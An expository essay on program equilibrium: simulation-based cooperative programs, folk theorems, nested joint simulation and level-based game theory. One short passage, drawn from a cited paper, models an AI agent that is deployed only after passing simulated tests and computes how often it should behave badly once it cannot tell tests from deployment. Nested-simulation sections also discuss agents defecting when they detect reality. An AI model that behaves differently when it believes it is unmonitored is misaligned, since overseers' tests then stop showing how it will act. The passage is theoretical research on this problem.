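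Alice also needs to know that the program she tested is the one that will manage her money. Bobble could hand over fake code, or change the real code after she has examined it. An honest company might still refuse to share its code to protect trade secrets. Finally, only Alice can simulate. If Bobble's program could also run hers before acting, each simulation might contain the other, and the model has no rule for when they stop.

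## Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

If both players can read each other's programs, they can avoid the regress by comparing the programs instead of running them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, used the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, like Howard's, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

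Tennenholtz also showed which payoffs this method can achieve in other games. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when all the others try to hold its payoff down, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some program equilibrium produces any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as no player gets less than its minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, which gives them 1.8 and 3.4. The first player accepts this because if it submitted any other program, the second player's program would defect and the first player would earn at most 1.

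These equilibria are as brittle as Howard's, since any change to a program's text breaks them. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan's February 2026 interview, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs defect against each other. Players who talk beforehand can agree on a text, but people who write longer programs separately are unlikely to produce identical ones.

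An obvious repair is to compare what the programs do, but no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) noted in *Program equilibrium*. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

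### A small chance of cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced comparison with simulation. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, ϵGroundedFairBot (the "grounded program" from here on), does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do whatever it does.

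Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each copy draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.1. A's program draws 0.63, so it runs B's program. That copy of B's program draws 0.41, so it runs A's program. The new copy of A's program draws 0.04 and cooperates. The copy of B's program therefore cooperates too, and so does A's original program. B's original program runs separately, with its own draws. Its run may be longer or shorter, but it also ends in cooperation.

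A run starts at least n simulations with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the run ends with probability 1. The program starts a simulation with probability 1 − ε, and the simulated copy faces the same situation as the original. The expected depth D therefore satisfies D = (1 − ε)(1 + D), which gives D = (1 − ε)/ε. The expected depth is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

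Two programs that only copy each other have no starting case, and the random stop provides one. The innermost simulated program cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each program above it copies that action, so the player cooperates too.

This can also be put as a pair of equations. Let x and y be the probabilities that A and B cooperate. Plain mutual copying requires only that x = y, so any shared probability is a fixed point. With random stopping, the equations are

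x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x

and their only solution is x = y = 1. Any ε above zero, however small, leaves full cooperation as the only fixed point.

### Why neither player gains by submitting something else

Suppose that B submits the grounded program and A submits some other program, which always finishes and cooperates with probability q against B's. B's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. A therefore expects

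3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε)

If ε is below 2/3, A's expected payoff rises with q, so A does best by always cooperating and gets 3. The grounded program also gets 3 against a copy of itself, so two copies form a program equilibrium. If ε is above 2/3, B's program cooperates blindly so often that A does better by defecting.

The calculation depends only on A's behaviour, so extra spaces or a different order of instructions make no difference. Oesterheld told Filan that the grounded program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

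The bound of 2/3 allows a large ε, but the larger ε is, the worse the grounded program does against a program that always defects. The grounded program gets 1 − ε on average and the defector gets 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.1, these payoffs are 0.9 and 1.3. Raising ε to 0.5 reduces the expected depth from 9 to 1, but the payoffs become 0.5 and 2.5.

### Turning strategies for repeated games into programs

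The grounded program resembles tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to the first round, and the result of the simulation corresponds to the previous move.

Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. The programmer chooses what the program does when it stops at random, and a response rule, π, that gives an action for each action the simulated opponent might take. Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program for playing the game once. If both programs use the same ε, each player's action has the same probabilities as its last move in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε.

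Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies. One of these is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat and the grounded program both lose a little to an opponent that always defects, because tit for tat cooperates in the first round and the grounded program sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent.

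Strategies with a longer memory do not fit this scheme. A player using grim trigger defects forever once the opponent has defected, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats the player's own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs both players' last actions. A program could get this information by running more simulations, but then the runs might never end.

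### Why three players cause trouble

The same problem arises with three players if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε = 0.1, the average number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third. A random stop ends only one branch, and the other branches can keep starting new simulations.

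Let h be the probability that the whole run ends. The program stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise ends only if two further runs both end, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that h is at most the smaller solution when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the run ends with probability only 1/9. The answer is again the least fixed point, because the probability of ending within a given depth starts at ε and rises towards the smaller solution.

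In some games, it is enough to simulate one other player at random. Suppose that each of three players either adds 1 to everyone's payoff or keeps 2 for itself, and that each program copies whichever player it simulates. If one player defects with probability q, each of the others defects with some probability p. A program that simulates finds the defector half the time and the other copier half the time, so

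p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

The defector gains q from its own defection and loses 2p from the others' defection, so defecting doesn't benefit it overall as long as ε is at most 1/3.

This method fails if the players need to know who defected first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3 for a defection in a simulation further down. If it guesses wrong, it gives the 3 points to the player who defected first.

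### Choosing the time step first

Cooper and colleagues solve this by treating a program's random numbers as part of its input. The program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a simulator can choose which list to give to the programs it runs. Their program then works as follows:

1. Go through the list until the first number below ε, and let T be how many numbers come before it.
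2. If T is 0, take an opening action without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including this one, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on until the first T have gone.
4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game with T earlier rounds, and apply a response rule to the whole history.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Then T is 3. The simulated programs receive lists on which T is 2, 1 or 0, so any simulations they start have even lower values of T. The run still branches, but every branch ends by the time it reaches 0.04, at most three levels deep.

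The number of simulations can still be enormous, and the expected running time is infinite when ε is small. But most of them are duplicates. With three players and T = 3, only nine are different. A program that stores each result and reuses it has a finite expected running time, which grows only polynomially in 1/ε as long as the response rule is quick to compute.

A simulated program can count the rounds before its own but not those after it, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation. Similarly, a player in a repeated game that ends at random does not know which round is the last. The trust game also required that a simulated player be unable to detect the simulation.

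### When the programs share their random numbers

If all the real programs receive the same list, they have the same T and simulate the same history, so they act like players in a repeated game who all remember the same past. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting. It covers any average payoffs that the players could get, even by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than its minimax payoff. If ε is small enough, programs of this kind have an equilibrium with those payoffs.

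In one example, three pirates have plundered 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a fair split and everyone gets 9 after fees. A lawyer hired by only one pirate cannot stop a defector. With shared random numbers, the other two pirates both see a defection in an earlier round and both hire a lawyer, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

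If a program uses private random numbers, the number it draws in a simulation may not match the one it draws in the real game. The programs therefore detect when a simulated program uses private random numbers, and can punish it. Oesterheld discussed with Filan what happens when a player has to choose a password. If the player has to use shared random numbers, everyone can predict the password, as in the Joint Project game. The threat of punishment, rather than secrecy, then has to prevent theft.

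The players can also create their own shared random numbers. Each includes a random string in its program, and the programs combine all the strings to generate the list. As long as at least one string is random, no player can influence the result by choosing a different string. However, finite strings can produce only finitely many lists, so T has a maximum. A program that detected that T was at its maximum could infer that it was not in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this too hard to exploit.

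### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program gives its own random numbers to the copies it runs. Its simulated history is consistent, but the other programs simulate different histories. Oesterheld describes two players who are both watching a third, Alice, for defection. One simulates a history in which Alice defects and the two of them punish her together, while the other simulates one in which everyone cooperates. So in the real game, the first player punishes Alice and the second cooperates.

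Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting three quarters of the time. It bases the decision on the number just after the first one below ε, which stays the same in every simulation run from a given list. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees either repeated defection, with probability 3/4, or none at all. What each sees is independent of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 really does, so both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. Pirate 1 averages about 11.19 when it defects and 9.44 when it cooperates, or 10.75 overall, more than the 10 it would get from always cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

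Independent punishments are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games without shared random numbers. The three-player game with transfers is one such game. A player who defects there with probability q gains 5q on average, but loses 3 when player 1 punishes the defection and another 3 when the remaining player stops cooperating, each with probability at least q(1 − ε). Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6.

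### What simulation cannot achieve

To find out whether cleverer programs could do better, Cooper and colleagues had to define programs that rely only on simulation. Their definition of these "simulationist" programs is inductive. A program that ignores its opponents, such as one that always defects, is simulationist. So is a program that uses its opponents' programs only by running them, and runs them only against the players' own programs or other simulationist programs. Without this last condition, a program could run its opponent against a program that compares texts, and learn about the opponent's text from how the opponent reacts.

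Some simulationist programs achieve more than those with time steps. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 2 keeps everything with probability q. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 expects (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. When q is 1/4, this is $2.25, more than the $2 player 2 gets by always returning $4.

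Player 1 can prevent this by simulating player 2 twice with independent random numbers and sending the money only if both simulations end in a fair split. Player 2's expected payoff is then (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest when q is 0. Player 2 can therefore submit a program that splits the money fairly. That program runs no simulations, so player 1 can run it any number of times.

The pirates, however, cannot all cooperate in any simulationist equilibrium without shared random numbers. (The proof excludes programs that punish an opponent by deliberately running forever.) Let a program's time step be the depth of the deepest chain of simulations it starts, which depends on its random numbers. If a program defects only when its time step is at least t, another program can see this only when its own time step is at least t + 1. The argument then goes as follows:

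1. Let t be the highest value that pirate 1's time step reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever its time step is t or more.
2. Punishing it by defecting is not enough, because pirate 1 would still average at least 3/4 of 14, or 10.5. Both of the others must hire lawyers. For this to deter pirate 1, pirate 2 has to see the defection with probability at least 3/4, so pirate 2's time step must reach t + 1 that often.
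3. Pirate 2 could likewise defect whenever its time step is at least t + 1. To deter it, pirate 1's time step must reach t + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
4. But t was the highest value that pirate 1's time step reaches that often, which is a contradiction.

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain this cooperation without shared random numbers, because they compare texts and don't need to detect defection in a simulation. So simulation avoids the brittleness of text comparison but loses some equilibria. Exactly which equilibria remain possible is an open question.

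### Running cost

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises random stopping because it can take a long time, and Filan finds it wasteful for two grounded programs to keep simulating each other when the answer will always be cooperation. Oesterheld replies that a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could recognise the pattern, draw the depth at random, and work out the result without running the simulations. For two grounded programs, it wouldn't even need to draw the depth. But this works only if the compiler can analyse the opponent's code, and a major advantage of simulation is that it works on code too opaque to analyse, such as a large neural network.

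In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, payoffs shrink as the programs take longer to run. The model still has a very general folk theorem, so penalizing computation time does not by itself rule out cooperation. But the theorem covers programs in general, and doesn't show that programs that stop at random run fast enough to sustain cooperation.

### Cooperating with programs that always cooperate

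The grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld is not sure this is a mistake, because the opponent may only look naive. For example, a player could choose at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets the first might then be in a simulation run by the second, which would punish it for defecting.

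Filan objects that in practice many opponents are naive, and that most things in the world, such as a water bottle, are not players. Oesterheld accepts that a tournament entrant should try to exploit badly written programs, but would be more careful with a program written by someone who knows the research.

It is also hard to tell which programs are safe to exploit. The grounded program would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the grounded program defected. Running the opponent against a program that always defects shows only how the opponent treats that program. In a repeated game, a player could defect once as a test, but a program that acts only once cannot. A programmer could add a rule to defect against any opponent that never reads its input, though Oesterheld regards such rules as tricks rather than a principled solution.

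### Choosing the default

The grounded program leads to cooperation only because its author made cooperation the default. If both programs defect when they stop at random, the equations become x = (1 − ε)y and y = (1 − ε)x. The only solution is x = y = 0, so neither program ever cooperates. Oesterheld makes a similar point about programs that search for proofs. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels to such a program, so its author has to design it to look for the good outcome.

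In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players at least have a reason not to defect by default. Against a program that defects by default and otherwise copies, a player who cooperates with probability q has an expected payoff of 1 + q(2 − 3ε). With ε = 0.1, the player expects 2.7 from always cooperating but 1 from submitting the same program. Two programs that defect by default are therefore not an equilibrium when ε is below 2/3.

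In other games, the players may disagree about which action should be the default. If each player in the Battle of the Sexes submits a program that copies the other program but defaults to that player's favourite action, the two programs choose the same action only about half the time.

The programs with time steps require the players to agree on even more. If the players use different values of ε, the programs still finish, but they no longer act like players in a single repeated game. The players also have to settle on one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such theorems, because they allow outcomes in which a player does barely better than if everyone were punishing it. If the players watched one common simulation, they would not have to coordinate their random numbers, though they might still have many equilibria to choose from.

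## Two players who watch the same nested simulation

Programs that simulate each other separately may see different histories, which makes it hard for several players to coordinate a punishment. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) avoid this problem by having all the players watch the same simulation before they act. They also treat the simulated agents as players who choose their own actions, whereas in a program game only the people who submit the programs are players.

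### Why a single simulation does not help

Suppose two AI agents are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A device takes their code, simulates them playing the game, and shows both real agents the result. The simulated agents have no such device, so they choose without seeing a result. The real agents then choose, and only their choices determine the payoffs.

An agent that sees a result on the screen knows that it is in reality, where its choice can no longer affect what the other does. It therefore gains a point by defecting, even if the other follows the rule of cooperating in reality when its opponent cooperated in the simulation. Both real agents defect whatever the screen shows, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, just as it would be if they played the game twice and only the second round counted.

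### A simulation inside each simulation

To put the simulated players in the same position as the real ones, the simulation has to include the device as well. The procedure is then as follows:

1. The device tries to simulate the players' whole situation, including the device itself. The attempt fails with a fixed probability, say 1%.
2. If the attempt fails, the players see an empty screen and choose their actions.
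3. If it succeeds, the simulated players go through the same procedure first. The players one level up then see what happened at every level below them, and choose their actions.
4. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

Suppose the first two attempts succeed and the third fails. The players in the inner simulation see an empty screen and act first. The players in the outer simulation see that result and act next. The real players see both results and act last.

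With a failure probability of 1%, there are 99 simulations on average, the same as the expected depth for a grounded program with ε = 0.01. Adding more players does not create more branches, because each simulation contains all the players.

Mutual copying has a definite outcome here, as it does for grounded programs, because the innermost players have nothing to copy and take a default action. If A cooperates by default and B defects, they swap actions at each level, so the number of simulations determines who defects in reality. The outcome is definite even when one player copies and the other does the opposite, a case that had no fixed point. If these two players both cooperate by default, their actions repeat every four levels.

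### The equivalence with a repeated game

Let p be the probability that an attempt to simulate succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the nested simulation is equivalent to a repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability p. The two games correspond in this way:

| Nested simulation | Repeated game |
|---|---|
| Innermost simulation | First round |
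| Reality | Last round |
| Results on the screen | History of earlier rounds |
| Probability p that a simulation runs | Probability p of another round |

The proof has two steps.

1. Take a repeated game in which only the last round pays. Chance can decide after each round whether to continue, or it can fix the number of rounds in advance without telling the players. This makes no difference to them. The nested simulation works in the second way, because all the attempts to simulate come before anyone acts. In both games, players who have seen t results don't know whether anyone will act after them. Any given strategies therefore lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
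2. Now let every round pay, but multiply all payoffs by 1 − p. If we number the first round 0, round t takes place with probability pᵗ, so its payoff has a weight of pᵗ(1 − p). When only the last round pays, round t counts if it is the last, which also has probability pᵗ(1 − p). The expected payoffs are therefore the same.

These are also the weights in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p, in which each round is worth p times as much as the one before. All three games therefore have the same equilibria.

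Experimenters use the second step because they cannot have people play forever. *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo, 2025) compares ways of paying people for games that end at random. In theory, paying for every round and paying only for the last round give risk-neutral people the same incentives. In the laboratory, however, paying for every round seemed to work best at making people think ahead. So people in a nested simulation, where only the game played in reality has payoffs, might cooperate less than the equivalence suggests.

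### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose both players follow grim trigger. They cooperate if the screen is empty or shows only cooperation, and defect if it shows any defection.

Consider a player who has seen no defection. If it cooperates, it can expect 3. If it defects, it gets 4 if it is in reality, which has probability 1 − p. Otherwise the players at every level above see the defection and defect too, so its real payoff is 1. Defecting is therefore worth

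4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p

This is no more than 3 if p is at least 1/3. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect, so defecting is a best response. Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation if the device's failure probability is at most 2/3, which is also the limit on ε for the grounded program.

With a failure probability of 1%, p is 0.99 and defecting is worth only 1.03. At 50%, the device runs only one simulation on average, but defecting is worth 2.5, still less than the 3 from cooperating. If p is below 1/3, even permanent punishment is too weak to sustain constant cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that in laboratory games where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, cooperation falls to low levels as people gain experience.

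Each player cooperates because the other player's real action may depend on what they do now. This reasoning doesn't require them to believe that similar players will choose alike, as some more controversial arguments for cooperation do. The device also gives the players a shared source of randomness, but that alone would not produce cooperation. If both only watched the same coin toss, each would still gain a point by defecting after either result.

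### Folk theorems and unfair outcomes

Cooperation is only one of many equilibria. If p is close enough to 1, the folk theorem for repeated games covers the same wide range of payoffs as the folk theorem for programs with shared random numbers. Kovařík and colleagues use the equivalence to extend the repeated-game theorem to the nested simulation, with any number of players.

Rasmusen (1992) explains that there are several folk theorems because theorists define "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" in different ways. He also considers perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to be best responses after every possible history. Even this stricter requirement rules out almost no behaviour over a finite part of an infinitely repeated game. Any run of the nested simulation is finite, so when p is high, almost anything could appear on the screen in equilibrium.

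Some of these equilibria are unfair. For example, one player could insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations on the screen is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if the other refuses. With p = 0.99, this gives the first player about 3.1 and the second about 2.7. The second player accepts because refusing would reduce its payoff to about 1. Constant mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

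In some games, the folk theorem also allows outcomes worse than every equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues expect players to usually avoid these, because each player can decline to use the device if it expects to do worse with it. But this option doesn't rule out the unfair split above, because both players still get more than the 1 they would without the device.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kovařík and colleagues also let the players decide at each level whether to allow a further simulation. Their strategies punish anyone who refuses. If a player refuses in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player defects immediately, and both players defect at every level above. A player who refuses gets a payoff of 1, while one who agrees and cooperates gets 3.

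### What a player believes about its own level

The calculation for grim trigger assumed that a player thinks it is in reality with probability 1 − p. More generally, Kovařík and colleagues show that a player who has seen m simulations should think it is n levels below reality with probability pⁿ(1 − p), regardless of m. With p = 0.99, a player who sees an empty screen and one who sees 200 simulations should both think there is a 1% chance that they are in reality. A player in the repeated game is equally uncertain about how many rounds are left.

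Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a coin and wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her twice and erases her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" say 1/2.

Most of this disagreement has no effect here. Before anything appears on the screen, players at all levels are in the same position. But by the time they act, they know how many simulations are below them, and each run has only one level with that number. Thirders and one group of halfers then agree on the probabilities.

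Other halfers follow a rule called generalised single halfing, which gives extra weight to runs in which a player acts fewer times. If p is 1/2 and the screen is empty, a player who follows this rule puts the chance that it is in reality at 72%, not 50%, so it expects about 3.16 from defecting, more than the 3 from cooperating. Critics find the rule unnatural because it gives odd results even in ordinary repeated games. For example, if a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, a player in the first round would put the chance of a second at only 1/3.

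Uncertainty about being in a simulation can affect behaviour even when only one agent is simulated. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies an agent that is deployed only if it behaves well in every simulated test. Suppose it gets 0 if it fails a test and, once deployed, gets 1 for behaving well and 3 for behaving badly. If it cannot tell tests from deployment or remember earlier tests, it has to behave well with the same probability x each time. With one test, its expected payoff is x(3 − 2x), which is highest when it behaves well three quarters of the time. With two tests, its expected payoff is x²(3 − 2x), which is highest when it always behaves well.

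### How players value simulated outcomes

In the model, players care only about their payoffs in reality. Kovařík and colleagues take no position on whether outcomes in a simulation matter in themselves. They assume that the people who build an AI agent want it to achieve something in the real world.

If a player instead counted its payoffs at every level equally, its incentives would be the same, because by the second step of the proof this only multiplies all expected payoffs by 1/(1 − p). But a player that cared only about its payoff at its own level would always defect, because the punishment would happen at other levels.

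The philosopher Adam Elga described a different way to influence a simulated agent, in which someone threatens to torture a villain, Dr. Evil, in a simulation unless he cooperates. This threat cannot work on an agent that cares only about reality, but the nested simulation does, because the agent's actions in a simulation affect its payoff in reality.

### If players can tell where they are

If the real players always know they are in reality, they defect, as they did with a single simulation. The simulated players' actions then make no difference.

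The damage can be smaller if players only sometimes know that they are in reality. Suppose p is 0.99 and each real player has a 10% chance of noticing that it is in reality, while simulated players never notice anything. A player who notices can safely defect, because nobody above will see it. The others still have good reason to cooperate, so each player expects 2.8 instead of 3.

Mistakes by simulated players can do more harm. A simulated player who wrongly concludes that it is in reality will defect and trigger punishment at every level above. If each player makes this mistake 0.5% of the time at each level, then with p = 0.99, the real players see a clean record only about half the time. With p = 0.5, they see a clean record 99% of the time because there are far fewer levels. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a device that often fails can work better than one that rarely does.

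Kovařík and colleagues argue that an AI agent may be unable to tell a simulation from reality, because it receives all its information as a stream of bits, which can be identical in both. They are replying to the objection that a conscious agent could always tell that it is not in a simulation, because a simulated agent would not really be conscious. Programmers also already test many simple agents that cannot tell a test from real use.

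Kovařík and colleagues take practical difficulties more seriously. In their example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give money to a charity if the other does too. Each submits a program that reads the donations from the simulations below and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. A trusted third party, Cecile, runs the nested simulation and donates the final amounts. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its output is the real donation. But if the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let players run the simulation together without a third party.

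### A limit on the number of simulations

If players know the limit on the number of simulations, some of them can also work out where they are. Suppose the device runs at most three simulations, and each attempt up to that limit succeeds with probability 0.8. Players who see three results know that they are in reality, so they defect. Players who see two know that anyone above them will defect anyway, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to players who see one result or none, so cooperation is impossible at every level.

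If every simulation up to the limit is certain to run, the device is useless in any game, because players can tell from the number of results whether they are in reality. The real players are therefore playing the original game. When the number of simulations is uncertain, a limit does less harm in some games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because even a finite number of rounds can support better outcomes than playing once.

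The chance of a further simulation can also vary without a fixed limit. For example, a person might have to pull a lever to start each simulation and become less willing to pull it over time. The equivalence still holds if the process is certain to stop eventually, but the rounds have different weights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger sustains cooperation as long as the chance of a further simulation never falls below 1/3.

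## Agents defined level by level

In the nested simulation, every player has the same role and the regress ends by chance. The regress also ends if the players have different ranks and each takes only lower-ranked players as input. An inductive definition can describe such players by starting with the simplest and building the rest from players already defined.

Alex Appel's *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a hierarchy of this kind. Appel presents it as a rough draft, admits making little progress with it, and says it may be a bad framework. But its definitions are precise, and they make it easy to tell which player has the advantage when one can see further than the other.

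### The definition

Let A₀ and B₀ be the actions available to players A and B, and write X → Y for the functions that take a member of X and return a member of Y. There are two starting cases:

- A level 0 strategy is an action, from A₀ or B₀.
- A level 1 strategy chooses an action in response to the opponent's action, so A₁ = B₀ → A₀ and B₁ = A₀ → B₀.

One rule produces all the higher levels. A strategy on level n+2 takes the opponent's level n+1 strategy and returns a level n strategy:

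Aₙ₊₂ = Bₙ₊₁ → Aₙ and Bₙ₊₂ = Aₙ₊₁ → Bₙ

| Level | Takes the opponent's | Returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | An action | Defect |
| 1 | Action | An action | Play a best response to what the opponent does |
| 2 | Level 1 strategy | An action | Pick the action that leads the opponent to respond best |
| 3 | Level 2 strategy | A level 1 strategy | Promise to copy an opponent that responds to promises |
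| 4 | Level 3 strategy | A level 2 strategy | Refuse to give in to an opponent that uses threats |

If one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies always produce an action for each player. Suppose A is on level 3 and B is on level 2. A's strategy takes B's strategy and returns a rule for responding to B's action. B's strategy takes this rule and returns an action. A's rule then takes B's action and returns an action for A. The process must end because every step uses up a level.

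No strategy in the hierarchy takes itself as input, which rules out players like Contrary, from the diagonal argument. Each table of responses covers only the level below, so the hierarchy also avoids Rubinstein's problem of having more tables than types. But the number of strategies grows very quickly. With two actions per player, there are 2 strategies on level 0, 4 on level 1, 16 on level 2 and 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, on level 3.

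Nigel Howard (a different Howard from the one who wrote the self-recognising program) had a similar idea in the 1960s, and developed it in a 1971 book on what he called metagames. A metastrategy is a rule for choosing a strategy based on the other player's strategy. Howard used metastrategies to argue for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that B submits the level 1 strategy of copying A's action, and A submits the level 2 strategy "cooperate if B's strategy is to copy, otherwise defect". Both cooperate and get 3. If B submits any other strategy, A defects and B gets at most 1. If A switches to defection, B copies it and A gets 1. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

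### The advantage of being one level up

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

A level 1 driver who plays a best response goes straight if the other swerves and swerves if the other goes straight. A level 2 driver sees this rule and works out that swerving would give it a payoff of 1 and going straight a payoff of 3, so it goes straight. In Appel's version, the level 2 driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, and the level 1 driver sees this and swerves.

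This is another example of the simulated player's power to commit. The level 1 driver is the simulator, since it learns the other driver's action before choosing its own. The level 2 driver does not learn the other's action in advance, but it knows how the other will respond, which is a greater advantage in Chicken.

The same thing happens at higher levels. A level 3 driver can adopt the rule of going straight whatever the other driver does. A level 2 driver sees the rule, finds that swerving gives a payoff of 1 and going straight gives 0, and swerves. Appel points out that if both drivers only want the highest payoff, the one who is a level higher should always commit to going straight.

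In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a level 2 player gains nothing against a level 1 player that plays a best response, because that player defects whatever it sees. A level 3 player can do better against a level 2 player by promising to copy its action, as Howard's fast computers did. The level 2 player then cooperates, and both get 3.

But the level 3 player can also ask for more. *My take on higher-order game theory*, a later post by a forum member called Nisan, suggests promising to cooperate only 51% as often as the opponent does. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, it then expects

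3 × 0.51q + (1 − q) = 1 + 0.53q

This rises with q, so the opponent always cooperates and gets 1.53. The level 3 player gets 3 + 0.49 = 3.49. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would give one player more without giving the other less. With these payoffs, the level 3 player could cooperate with a probability as low as 34%, which would give it 3.66 and the opponent 1.02, barely more than the opponent would get from mutual defection.

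A level 4 player can reverse this. It sees how the level 3 player chooses its promises, so it can choose to cooperate 34% of the time if the level 3 player promises unconditional cooperation, and to defect otherwise. The level 3 player then gets 1.02 from that promise and at most 1 from any other.

Appel makes a similar point with the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can also set off a bomb, by far the worst outcome for both. A level 3 player can threaten to use the bomb if the opponent defects, while planning to defect itself if the opponent cooperates. A level 2 opponent gives in and gets 0. A level 4 player would decide beforehand to ignore such threats, so a level 3 opponent that saw this would have no reason to make one. Appel thinks people reach this level quite naturally when they decide not to reward coercion.

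A higher level does not help in every game. In matching pennies, if players can't randomise, whoever responds last wins. A level 2 player loses to a level 1 player because it has to choose heads or tails, and the level 1 player sees that choice before responding. A level 3 player beats a level 2 player because it picks a rule for responding and applies it after the other has chosen. A level 4 player loses to a level 3 player, and so on, so the player on the odd-numbered level always wins. If the players can toss coins that their opponents cannot see, the player on the even-numbered level can win half the time.

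(Behavioural economists use "level-k" for something slightly different. A level-k player best responds to an imagined opponent one level down, while a player in Appel's hierarchy sees its actual opponent's strategy. Experiments have measured what such extra levels of reasoning earn.)

### When neither player is higher

Suppose two level 2 drivers meet. Each needs a level 1 strategy as input, but the other driver doesn't have one, so the definition gives no outcome. If each assumes the other is at level 1, both go straight and crash.

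Appel connects this to the problem of commitment races. A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight can only swerve, so each has a reason to commit first, before it learns anything. Going first need not mean going earlier in time. If the drivers can read each other's decision procedures, the driver whose procedure takes the other's choice as given goes second, even if it has the faster computer.

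A player can try to work out the opponent's level and play one level higher. This works if the opponent's level is fixed. If both players do this, they go into a loop, because each increase in one player's level calls for an increase in the other's.

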